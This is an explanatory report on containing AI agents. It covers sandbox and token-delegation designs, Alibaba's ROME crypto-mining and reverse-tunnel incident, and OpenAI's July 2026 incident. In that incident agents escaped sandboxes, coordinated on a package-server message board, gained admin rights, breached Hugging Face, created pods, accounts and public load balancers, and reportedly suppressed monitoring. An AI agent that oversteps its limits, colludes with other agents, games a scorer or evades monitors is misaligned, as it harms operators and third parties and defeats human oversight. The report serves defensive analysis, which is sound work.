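In Red Hat's failed-checkout example, if the three agents run in one process, the metrics agent can read customer data that the log agent has loaded into memory. The runbook agent needs only files, but it can reach the metrics system because another agent needs it. Credentials and cached data also remain after an agent finishes, and the next agent can find them. Splitting the work among specialists prevents these problems only if their environments are also separate.

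In Red Hat's supervisor pattern, Claude runs in Anthropic's cloud and divides the investigation among agents that use a smaller model and work in separate sandboxes on the company's cluster. Each network rule specifies a destination and the program that may contact it. When Red Hat tested the rules on its cluster, the sandbox blocked an agent's call to the local model until the dispatcher added a rule for it. The sandbox software, OpenShell, was still a planned feature of Red Hat's AI products in July 2026. Red Hat says creating and configuring so many sandboxes can add delay, and recommends a single sandbox when a task needs only one system.

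Agents in separate sandboxes can still influence each other through their reports. A malicious log entry could distort the log agent's summary, which could lead Claude to give the metrics agent a harmful task. The attacker would still have much less power than with direct access to all three systems. Task descriptions can also leak information. Red Hat warns that one containing a customer's email address would reveal the address to Anthropic, even if the logs never left the cluster.

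Claude Code scans each subagent's report for text that imitates Claude Code's system messages or mentions permission settings, and marks any it finds. Anthropic notes that the scan doesn't determine whether content is malicious and can't replace limits on what a subagent can access.

Operators can also draw the boundary around a session. Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* describes a Kubernetes setup in which a dispatcher assigns each Claude session to a fresh pod and the system deletes the pod afterwards. The pod has no Kubernetes credentials, so commands in it can't use the cluster's API to start more pods. Its network policy permits only name lookups, calls to Anthropic's API and incoming messages from the dispatcher. Its only Anthropic credential is a key for a single work environment. This setup keeps sessions apart, but agents within the same session would still share a pod.

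Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also isolates each session in its own microVM. Its *What We Learned Building Cloud Agents* (2026) argues that each session must also inherit the permissions of the engineer who started it, in every system it touches, so that a junior engineer can't use an agent to reach something only senior staff may use. Cognition also wants a tamper-evident log of every action, so that an investigator can trace each one to a person.

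An agent that inherits an engineer's permissions can do no more than the engineer can, but that can still be far more than its task requires. An engineer who can deploy software to customers may ask an agent only to correct a spelling mistake, so the operator still has to limit the session to what the task needs. Cognition can also save a session, shut down its machine and resume it days later. If the engineer has changed jobs in the meantime, the session should get their current permissions. Cognition sells this infrastructure and has a reason to stress how hard it is to build, but the requirement applies to anyone who runs agents for many people.

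### Tokens that record who acts for whom

Tokens are the usual way to pass on an engineer's permissions without sharing their password. Under the OAuth standard, a program gets limited access to an online service by receiving an access token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. An extension called OAuth token exchange, published in 2020 as RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another that identifies both the program and the person it is acting for.

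Suppose an engineer, Alice, gives a task to agent A. A sends the authorization server, which issues the tokens, Alice's token and one that identifies A. The server returns a token with Alice as the subject and A as the actor. If A hands the work to agent B, the server can issue another:

subject: Alice; current actor: B; previous actor: A.

A service that receives this token can log the whole chain. Under the standard, it should base its access decision on Alice and B, and treat A as information only. Token exchange also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only Alice. Her own actions and an agent's then look the same in the log.

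Recording who acts for whom doesn't by itself limit what anyone can do. A can request a token that gives B fewer rights, but the authorization server decides what the new token allows. If the server's policy is carelessly written, B could end up with more authority than A, just as a cloud server can end up with more authority than the agent that launched it if it is given a broader role.

An attenuated token lets its holder narrow the permissions it grants before passing it on. Macaroons, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, are a well-known example. A holder can add conditions to a macaroon, such as "read only" or "expires at noon", and the recipient can't remove them.

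The design uses a keyed hash, H, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The service has a secret key, K, and gives A a token with an identifier, id, and a signature, s₀. A adds condition c₁ before passing the token to B, and B adds c₂ before passing it to C:

s₀ = H(K, id)
s₁ = H(s₀, c₁)
s₂ = H(s₁, c₂).

C receives id, both conditions and s₂. When C uses the token, the service recomputes the signatures from K and checks each condition. To remove c₂, C would need s₁, which B never passed on and C can't work out from s₂. The result is

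rights(C) = rights(A) ∩ c₁ ∩ c₂,

the same form as Landlock's rule for child processes. Unlike with token exchange, A and B can do this without contacting a server. But the basic design doesn't record who added each condition, so an operator who needs an audit trail has to add one.

A and B still have their own, broader tokens. If all three agents share a filesystem and A's token is in a file, C can use that token instead. Attenuation therefore works best with separate sandboxes. Even then, agents with different tokens could combine their access through unsanctioned communication, since the tokens limit each agent separately.

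### A prohibition passed through three agents

Suppose Alice asks agent A to remove duplicate records from a database without changing the billing table. A tells subagent B to remove duplicates from the database. B lists five tables, including billing, and tells subagent C to delete every repeated row in them. C deletes two real charges for the same amount because they look like duplicates.

This could happen without any agent disobeying. A left the prohibition out of its summary, perhaps because it expected the duplicates to be elsewhere, and B couldn't pass on something it never received. If, for illustration, each handoff had an independent 95% chance of preserving the prohibition, it would reach C about 90% of the time. If A instead started twenty subagents directly, the chance that all of them received it would be only 36%. Real omissions would probably not be independent, since an agent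 that forgets a rule once may leave it out of every task it writes.

Now suppose A's token allows it only to read the billing table. B's and C's tokens derive from A's, so they have the same limit. C still receives the bad instruction and tries to delete the rows, but the database rejects the request. The limit holds even if C finds A's broader token, because Alice's limit was in that token from the start. It fails if any of the agents can find another credential that allows changes to billing.

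A kernel limit can do the same for files. If the operator starts the whole coding tool under Landlock rules that make the billing records directory read-only, commands from all three agents on that machine run under those rules, regardless of what the agents tell each other.

Many instructions, such as "keep the code easy to read", are too vague to turn into limits that the kernel can enforce. For runs without a user present, Claude Code has an option that adds the same text to the instructions of every subagent, including nested ones but not forks, which already have the parent's instructions. Subagents then receive the text but may still fail to follow it. For rules that a program can check, users can write a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before each tool call by any agent in the session and that can block the call. A hook could block any command that names the billing table, but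 it would fail if the script misread the command.

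## Training GPUs put to another use: Alibaba's ROME

An agent may be able to get around its limits without a new environment by using the computers it already has for something else. On December 31, 2025, researchers affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba published a paper on ROME, a coding agent they had trained. In a subsection on safety data, they reported that an agent had opened an unrequested connection from a cloud machine to an outside computer. They also found that GPUs they needed for training were being used to mine cryptocurrency. GPUs are processors that do many calculations at once, which suits them to both model training and mining, where computers earn newly issued currency by doing huge numbers of calculations.

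Nothing in the team's account suggests that the agent asked a control plane for another container or server. The team had already provisioned the GPUs, so a check on requests for new machines would not have blocked anything.

### How ROME's training worked

ROME has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026). The team first trained it on code, general text and recordings of stronger models at work, including Anthropic's Claude. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

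The system consists of three programs. ROLL, the training framework, updates the model. ROCK creates and manages the sandboxes, and iFlow CLI is the agent framework.

In a typical coding task, ROCK starts a sandbox with the software the task needs. iFlow CLI sends the task and the history so far to a proxy, which forwards them to a copy of the model that ROLL runs. iFlow CLI then runs the model's commands in the sandbox. Tests score the finished work, and ROLL uses the score to train the model. Running and updating the model, the work that most needs GPUs, happens outside the sandbox.

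According to Alibaba's *Overview* of ROCK, the system supports containers and can create and destroy environments quickly. An operator can set a sandbox's resources when creating it, check what it consumes and stop it. The team also mentions controls on outgoing traffic and an execution boundary that it assumed would hold. But its account of the incident doesn't list the rules in place, such as which outside addresses a sandbox could contact or whether it had a GPU, so it is hard to know whether a limit failed or nobody had set one.

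### From firewall alerts to tool calls

Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach the internal network, and some traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining. At first the team treated this as an ordinary security problem, perhaps a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs.

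The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The team also found from the logs that the agent had started the tool calls and code that led to the traffic.

The connection to the outside computer was a reverse SSH tunnel. SSH is a standard way to control a remote computer over an encrypted connection. Firewalls often block connections that start outside and allow those that start inside. A reverse tunnel starts inside, but the computer at the other end can then send traffic back through it. Whoever controlled that computer might have gained access to the cloud machine despite the rules against incoming connections. The team wrote that the agent opened and used the tunnel, but did not say what the agent used it for or who was at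 the other end.

The first warning came from this firewall, outside the sandboxes, not from the team's training curves, which track how well the model is learning. A small diversion of GPUs would be easy to miss there. If mining took 5 of 1,000 GPUs, for example, training would slow by about half a percent.

The matching times are much stronger evidence if the team could trace each alert to a single sandbox. Reinforcement learning often runs many sandboxes in parallel, so some agent is running code at almost any moment, and an alert would coincide with a tool call by chance. The team refers to specific episodes, which suggests it could trace the alerts this way, but it did not publish the timestamps or logs.

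### Why an agent would mine cryptocurrency

The team called the events "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. Nobody had prompted the agent to mine or to open a tunnel, and the tasks required neither.

The word "instrumental" is ambiguous, since it could mean that the agent mined cryptocurrency as a step towards some goal or only that mining was a by-product of its tool use. The press mostly chose the first meaning. The Block wrote that the agent had apparently decided that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the case to instrumental convergence, the idea OpenAI had raised about o1-preview. The team published no reasoning by the model that supports either claim. In the o1-preview case, it is clear how access to the Docker daemon led to the flag, but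 nobody has explained how mined cryptocurrency would have helped ROME with a coding task.

Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rejects the idea that ROME consciously chose to mine and treats the mining as a way to get a higher score. This explanation has the same difficulty, since mining doesn't make software pass its tests. Live Science also says the trigger is unclear and suggests that ROME's training data may have included material on mining. That could explain how ROME was able to mine, but not what led it to start.

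Reinforcement learning can strengthen a useless action that happens to occur in successful episodes, so the agent could have developed a habit of mining even if it served no purpose. Mining would then probably have become more common as training went on. The team instead describes violations with "no clear temporal pattern", which fits better with an occasional trigger, such as a certain type of task or a particular piece of software.

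It isn't certain that ROME was the agent. The team writes that it encountered the behaviour while recording agents' work on tasks, and it discusses the incident alongside the training data, as something it corrected in later training. Stronger models produced many of the recordings ROME learned from, so one of those models could have been responsible. But the same passage also refers to records from reinforcement learning, which suggests the agent was ROME. The news reports name ROME without mentioning this uncertainty.

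### What the team changed

The team sorted the unsafe behaviour it found in its logs into three groups. Safety and security covered harmful actions, whether the agent came up with them or an attacker induced them. Controllability covered breaches of the limits and rules that people had set, and trustworthiness covered deception and actions that nobody could trace or interpret.

The team then collected, bought and generated examples of such problems, and built a system that hid them in ordinary tasks. In one example, the task steers an agent editing code towards changing protected system files as a shortcut. The system could hide a problem in the prompt, the project's files or a tool's description. For each kind of problem, the team prepared reference solutions that avoided it, for both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

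These examples seem a better defence against attackers than against the behaviour the team reported. In most of the traps the team describes, something in the task pushes the agent towards an unsafe action, whereas the mining and the tunnel supposedly arose without such a push. The training may still help if the model learns to be generally cautious about protected systems. The team doesn't say in its account of the incident whether the alerts stopped.

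Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* and Live Science both report that the team also put tighter restrictions on the model. The team's own account of the incident describes only the new training data, so an operator can't learn from it which firewall rule or sandbox setting would have prevented the problem. That detail would be useful, because a sandbox restriction would work even on a model that had learned nothing from the new data.

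### A malicious package, or a security exercise

sfv, in *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the agent had been trying to copy itself out of Alibaba's systems. A commenter replied with a simpler explanation: the agent might have installed a malicious software package. A reverse tunnel is of little use to an agent that is already running inside Alibaba Cloud, but an outside attacker who wants to look around for machines to mine on would find it very useful.

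This explanation fits most of what the team reported. Coding agents often install packages, and a malicious package would begin its work during a tool call. The traffic would then coincide with the agent's tool calls, and the logs would correctly show that the agent had started the step that led to it. A malicious package would also explain why mining and a tunnel turned up together, though they have little to do with each other in a coding task. The team knew that packages could be dangerous, since its own traps include projects with vulnerable dependencies, but it doesn't explain how it ruled this out. The text of one tool call might settle the matter by showing whether the model wrote a mining command or only asked for a package.

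Other readers suspected that an employee had been mining, or that an attacker had inserted instructions into the agent's input. No published evidence supports either suspicion.

In March 2026, after the story had spread, a statement appeared on X that readers took to be Alibaba's reply. According to the statement, a model that was supposed to investigate abnormal processor use on a server strayed from that task and simulated a cryptocurrency miner to create a suspicious process. This would explain why mining came up, but it is hard to reconcile with the paper.

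| | The paper | The later statement |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Did not call for mining or a tunnel | A security audit of a server |
| Mining | Used GPU capacity meant for training | A simulated miner |
| Location | Outside the intended sandbox | Inside a strictly isolated sandbox |
| Detection | The team first suspected an ordinary security problem | Monitoring caught it immediately |
| Frequency | Violations in several runs | One incident |
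| Tunnel to an outside computer | Yes | Not mentioned |

The statement and the paper may describe different events, or the statement may cover only one of the several events that the paper groups together. If the statement fully describes the same incident, the paper overstated what happened, and the claim that an agent left its sandbox is probably wrong.

The paper also doesn't report how many violations there were, how many GPUs were involved, how long the mining lasted or whether it earned anything. The most important omission is how the agent reached the GPUs. If the sandbox had a GPU, the agent needed only to run a program there, and "outside the bounds of the intended sandbox" would describe only the network traffic. If the sandbox had no GPU, code from inside it must have reached the training servers some other way, which would be a much more serious containment failure.

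Press coverage doesn't fill these gaps, because it relies on the same few paragraphs. The story spread in March after Alexander Long, who runs the AI company Pluralis, pointed them out on X. Neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately answered questions from Axios or The Block. The OECD incident database entry *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026) is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so it adds no confirmation. OpenAI gave the evaluator METR (2026) access to data for its investigation of OpenAI's July incident, but no outside investigator has reported similar access to ROME's logs.

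The alerts probably happened, since a company has little to gain from inventing a security failure on its own servers. Something an agent ran probably set them off. There is only weak evidence that a model chose to mine, or wanted money or computing power.

### Permission to hold a GPU and permission to use it

Whoever started the mining, it used capacity that the team had properly allocated. A system can allocate compute well, by deciding who gets a machine, how large it is and for how long, without controlling which work may run on the machine or for whose benefit.

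A check at launch sees only the request. Suppose a cluster decides on the basis of the number of GPUs, the hours, the role and the network settings:

decision = f(GPUs, hours, role, network).

A training job and a mining job that both request eight GPUs for ten hours, with the same role and network, get the same decision from f, however strict f is. The operator could add a field for the job's purpose, but the requester fills it in, and even an honest answer can become false if the job changes an hour after launch.

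Non-amplification doesn't help either. An agent that may run code on a GPU for any purpose can start a mining program there without breaking the rule, because the program has no more authority than the agent did. Control groups have the same gap, since they limit how much a program uses but not what it computes.

On many servers, an operator can control use by listing the programs that may run. A web server, for example, doesn't need a compiler or a cryptocurrency miner. Such a list works badly for a coding agent, whose job is to run newly written code. Restricting the hardware is easier. If a task only involves editing and testing ordinary software, the operator can give it a sandbox with no GPU and no network access to the training GPUs. If a task needs a GPU, the operator has to monitor what happens after launch.

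Alibaba Cloud's *FAQ about detection and response* describes what such monitoring looks for. According to the FAQ, a server is running a mining program if its processor use rises sharply, for example to 80% or more, while an unknown process keeps sending data. The company's security service also raises alerts about communication with mining pools, which are groups of miners that share their work and earnings.

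Heavy GPU use is a poor warning sign on a training cluster, because the owner wants the GPUs busy all the time. Unknown processes are also normal if agents write and run their own programs. The destination of network traffic is more informative, because a coding task rarely has a reason to contact a mining pool. An operator can also allow outgoing connections only to the few services a task needs, such as a package index. This restriction would have blocked a direct tunnel to an unapproved address, whether the model or a malicious package had opened it. It wouldn't stop a program from wasting GPU time without using the network, so the operator still has to compare the GPU time a job uses with the work it produces.

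## Pods, accounts and load balancers made by agents: OpenAI's research cluster in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents created several new environments, which nobody has shown ROME's agent did. During a cybersecurity test, they escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They later took administrative control of a cluster inside OpenAI. Along the way they created accounts, pods and load balancers, and joined outside machines to Hugging Face's private network. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on August 26.

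### One container per run, and one package server for many

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified vulnerability. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

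Each run had its own container with a shell, Python and tools for installing software. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately, so an agent that took over its container would not automatically get internet access. Some workloads had no internet access, and others could read web pages through a centrally controlled cache.

OpenAI ran its own package server, using a product called Artifactory, and didn't let the containers contact public package registries. The server fetched software packages from outside and passed copies to the containers. This common arrangement replaces many outside connections with a single route that the operator can watch.

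It also connected the containers. An agent couldn't contact another agent's container, but both could contact the server, and the server stored things. One agent could leave a file there for another to find. The server could also reach the internet, so an agent that could make it fetch an address of the agent's choosing had a way out. In effect,

reach(agent) = its own connections ∪ the connections of every service it can direct.

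Lampson's 1973 rule would have required OpenAI either to confine the package server as tightly as the agents or to trust it not to help them. The server met neither condition, because it had wider network access than the agents and contained several undiscovered flaws.

Many workloads also logged in to the server with the same credential, so agents could write files there without exploiting any flaw. Their first message board relied only on this access. A shared login makes it harder to tell from the server's records which run did what, although OpenAI had designed its network controls partly to address poor attribution.

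However, the shared credential mattered less than the shared server. OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on July 5 and 6, and by July 8 agents had built another board. According to Wijk and colleagues, the new board needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, and Artifactory isn't designed to keep its users from seeing each other's activity. Giving each run its own login would have improved the records, but to separate the runs, OpenAI would have needed to give each one its own storage on the server or its own server.

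### From a note in May to the clean-up in July

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note on the package server asking for a missing file, the first post on a message board |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator rights on the server and create two accounts |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the runs continue |
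| July 4–6 | The server fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI finds the compromise and rebuilds it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new board |
| July 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 | Agents take control of a cluster at OpenAI, and OpenAI starts stopping the runs |
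| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion and begins the clean-up |

Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned board between July 8 and July 13, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these experiments took no part.

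Many of the participants had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the right answer for any task. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answer, though OpenAI hadn't implemented such a check. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

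Some agents also used the board to assign work to other agents without launching subagents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. A few agents ran experiments at another agent's request, even though this risked failing their own tasks. OpenAI believes this behaviour grew out of training with an official tool that lets a model start a small number of subagents and exchange information with them. A limit on starting subagents, like those in Codex and Claude Code, would not have applied here because OpenAI's evaluation system had started all of these agents.

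### Alerts that did not stop the runs

Around May 26, an internal OpenAI team saw instances of unauthorized internet access and an agent using the message board, but training and evaluation continued.

The June 27 alert was about an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

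On July 5, after the server had failed, responders found an unauthorized account, unauthorized repositories and plugins that could run commands. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator rights. The rebuilt server came online early on July 6. Just under 47 hours later, after the evaluations had resumed, agents again reached the internet through it.

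OpenAI says the monitoring it has since installed, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the June 27 alert came two weeks before the breach, and people investigated it correctly. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the board or understand its significance in early July. How people handled the alerts was at least as much a problem as the monitoring.

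The July 19 alert came at 12:03 UTC and led to a shutdown, but responders only began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents took control of a cluster machine, created at least two pods and made another administrator account.

### Administrator accounts

An account can outlast an environment and give whoever uses it new authority, though it isn't an environment itself. The package server created the accounts at the request of agents that had obtained administrator rights. The agents' runs were only supposed to install packages, so creating the accounts plainly broke non-amplification.

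Each account was a new identity not tied to any employee or run. Agents with administrator rights could add plugins to the server, and the plugins ran with the server's permissions and network connections. The network limits on the agents' containers therefore did little to restrict them.

Monitoring was slow to find the first accounts. Agents created two on June 26, and responders reported finding an unauthorized account on July 5, after the server had failed. The account that an agent made at 16:48 on July 19 lasted until 00:55 the next day, more than seven hours after OpenAI began stopping the runs. Only someone with authority over the server could delete it.

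Deleting every account might not have kept the agents out. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials. OpenAI had to replace what the server trusted as well as remove the accounts.

### Privileged pods in OpenAI's cluster

The package server ran on a Kubernetes cluster. On July 19, agents that could already run programs in one of the server's containers used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to gain root on the machine running the container. A kernel update would have fixed the flaw. From that machine, the agents gained administrator rights over the cluster and created a privileged pod with access to the host's files. They also obtained a copy of a cluster machine's disk. The first pod failed to attach it, but a second pod succeeded shortly afterwards.

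Kubernetes created these pods in response to requests made with stolen authority. A namespace quota or a pod security standard can restrict an ordinary user's requests, but a cluster administrator can change both. OpenAI doesn't say which service account the pods ran as, but it probably mattered little, because a pod with that much access to its host can usually use any credentials stored there.

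OpenAI also does not describe the network limits on the pods. The pods ran outside the agents' sandboxes, in the cluster that hosted the package server, so rules attached to the sandboxes would not have covered them, though limits on the whole cluster might have.

Unusual requests involving the server's roles triggered the 12:03 alert hours before the first pod appeared, so the monitoring covered some of the activity that led to the pods. But the agents had also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An agent that can create its own environment and switch off the tool's sensors can escape monitoring even if the tool was set up correctly. OpenAI does not report that any agent used the sensor credentials.

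The cluster's operators had to terminate six pods that models had created. They reinstalled the compromised machines and then started rebuilding the entire cluster, because they could no longer trust anything the agents might have changed.

### Pods in Hugging Face's clusters

Early on July 12, agents used access taken from Hugging Face to create a privileged pod in one of Hugging Face's clusters, with access to the host's files, processes and network connection. Shortly afterwards they created a pod in a second cluster. Kubernetes again created the pods for a caller with valid credentials, and none of the restrictions of OpenAI's sandbox carried over to them.

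Because the first pod used its host's network connection, any limits Hugging Face had placed on individual pods may not have applied to it. The pod also ran on Hugging Face's computers, so OpenAI could stop the agent that was giving it orders but could not monitor the pod or turn it off. Only Hugging Face could remove it.

That was more work than deleting one object. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents built a self-restarting fleet across eleven nodes. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes rebuilding the compromised nodes and replacing credentials. The company detected the intrusion with software that uses language models to sort security signals. The attack happened over a weekend, and the company has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

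Hugging Face also added stricter admission controls, the rules a cluster applies before it accepts a new pod or other object. These rules can reject a privileged pod even if the requester has permission to create pods. As in OpenAI's cluster, they help only if the requester can't change them.

### Public load balancers

Agents found credentials for OpenAI's cloud account among the secrets they read on July 19, and used the credentials to create load balancers that accepted connections from the internet. The load balancers may have exposed a limited part of the infrastructure that ran OpenAI's research containers.

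The cloud provider created the load balancers for a caller with valid credentials, as it would for any engineer. A load balancer doesn't run the agent's programs, so the identity that matters is the one used to make the request, which belonged to OpenAI's own systems.

Most of the limits on the agents applied to outbound traffic, while a load balancer lets traffic in. ROME's tunnel had a similar effect, but it worked only as long as a program kept running inside. A load balancer belongs to the cloud account, so it stays open after the agent's run ends and even after someone rebuilds the cluster.

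OpenAI hasn't said whether its monitoring detected the creation of the load balancers, how long they existed or whether anyone outside used them. Anyone with the right permissions in the cloud account could have deleted them. On July 20 OpenAI added controls that block the creation of internet-facing load balancers. This is a better fix than deleting them afterward, since it also stops requests made with a stolen credential, provided the credential can't be used to change the controls.

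### Outside machines on a private network

Agents sometimes created resources without using the victim's control plane. In May, during an unrelated training run, agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials to start a small relay program on Spaces, the company's application-hosting service, and then started a second one through the first. In July, agents took over a container belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Modal confirmed that they had compromised the customer's application but not Modal's platform.

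The agents then joined outside machines to Hugging Face's private network. Tailscale (2026), which makes the software for that network, reported that the agents used one reusable key to enroll 181 nodes (computers or containers registered on the network). Hugging Face described the attackers' sandboxes as short-lived, so some of the 181 may have been the same environment registering again.

The network gave each node the identity of a machine used for Hugging Face's automated software tests, with all the access such machines had. It checked only the key, so it couldn't detect that the nodes were running somewhere else. The network's rules for test machines applied to the nodes, but a machine at Modal also had its own internet connection, which Hugging Face didn't control, and so could carry data out of the private network.

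An agent turned off the reporting that Tailscale's program sends from each node. Tailscale points out that the machine at the other end of a connection can still record the connection if the customer has enabled those logs, but doesn't say whether Hugging Face had. Hugging Face could expel the nodes and cancel the key, but only Modal or its customer could shut down the machines.

Tailscale recommends having the cloud platform confirm each test machine's identity with a short-lived token, so that there is no permanent key to copy. The company has an interest in recommending its own features, but the advice is sound, and it admits that it hadn't made this safer option obvious enough. Customers can also require approval for every new node, in which case 181 requests from unfamiliar addresses would have been hard to miss.

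### Changing what the next container runs

On July 9 the agents tried to control a new environment that OpenAI's evaluation system would create, rather than create one themselves. They replaced the package server's stored copy of a trusted container image, the template used to start a container, with their own image. If the evaluation system had started a target container from that image, the agents' code would have run with that system's authority.

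OpenAI found no evidence that any workload used the altered image. Still, a check on who may create containers would not have caught a workload using it, because the request would have come from the right system and named the right image. Operators can reduce the risk by identifying images by a cryptographic hash of their contents instead of by name.

### Six pods, 22 accounts and 311 repositories

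Early on July 20, responders terminated six pods that models had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for messages.

These numbers count only what remained to be removed. According to OpenAI's timeline, an unidentified person deleted agent-made pods at 17:11 on July 19, before responders began stopping the runs, so agents may have created more than six pods. The timeline gives creation dates for only three administrator accounts, two of them on the server that OpenAI took offline on July 5, so it's unclear how long most of the 22 had existed.

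The counts are also a poor measure of danger, because one privileged pod can give an agent control of a whole machine, while a message repository only lets agents exchange messages.

OpenAI took longer to find everything than to remove it. It reported that by July 23 it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family, but on July 29 it found another version of the model still running with little traffic, and shut that down too.

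### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first stopped ExploitGym and cut off outgoing network access for its research containers. It then removed the package server from that environment. Its longer-term plan assumes that an agent may take over any single workload, service or machine.

OpenAI now requires high-risk model code to run in a sandbox based on a virtual machine, and on July 20 it required microVMs for all workloads in its research container service. High-risk workloads have separate network controls at the sandbox and at the cluster. OpenAI also prohibits them from reaching the internet through another service, and has added controls meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network boundary.

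On July 9, two agents separately gained root on the virtual machine around their test sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outgoing network controls blocked it, so it went through the package server instead. A stronger sandbox might have stopped both agents earlier, but agents had already reached the internet through the server on July 8, before either of these two broke out. Removing the server and adding the rule against indirect access therefore do more to close that route than a microVM does.

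The cluster takeover on July 19 also started in one of the package server's containers. Requiring agents' code to run in microVMs doesn't protect the services the agents call, so OpenAI has to isolate those services as well. It says it is isolating, restricting or replacing them, which suggests the work was unfinished in August. MicroVMs also have flaws, as the two KVM disclosures that summer showed.

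The second network layer is useful because a pod outside the sandbox could still be inside the cluster, where a cluster-level rule limits it even if nobody has written a rule for that pod. But if the cluster's administrators can change the cluster-level rule, an agent with their rights can too. Network boundaries therefore have to be enforced from a system that the cluster's own credentials don't give access to.

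OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. This default is a change from June 27, when staff had a true alarm and decided to continue. In August OpenAI was still building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once, and a mechanism to end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert. Neither would remove an account or load balancer that an agent had already made.

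OpenAI is also changing how it trains its models. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra calls relying only on more secure test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will keep getting better at finding holes. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they were given the instructions and surrounding software from its public products. A company running tens of thousands of agents would still see some attempts.

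### Lawsuits and later disclosures

Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI about the incident, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in September and sued on November 16.

Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. California wants court orders that would change how the company works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The news reports don't include the number of incidents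 in which agents created accounts or launched compute.

California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The best public evidence for this is probably OpenAI's own account of July 5 to 7. It says that OpenAI found that agents had taken over the package server, and that the company resumed the evaluations within two days. OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the flaw it knew about and that the agents then used a different one. But it has acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

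OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

Boone also notes OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. That weakens confidence in any plan that depends on alerts, including the 30-minute rule.

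### How much of this anyone has checked

METR and Redwood's investigation doesn't cover most of what the agents made at OpenAI. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and the investigators concentrated on the last week, but the pods and load balancers in OpenAI's systems date from July 19. The investigators also agreed to leave out the extent of the security breach, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication.

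The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI for information about those pods, accounts and load balancers. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings. The evidence about Hugging Face is better because Hugging Face and Tailscale each published their own reports.

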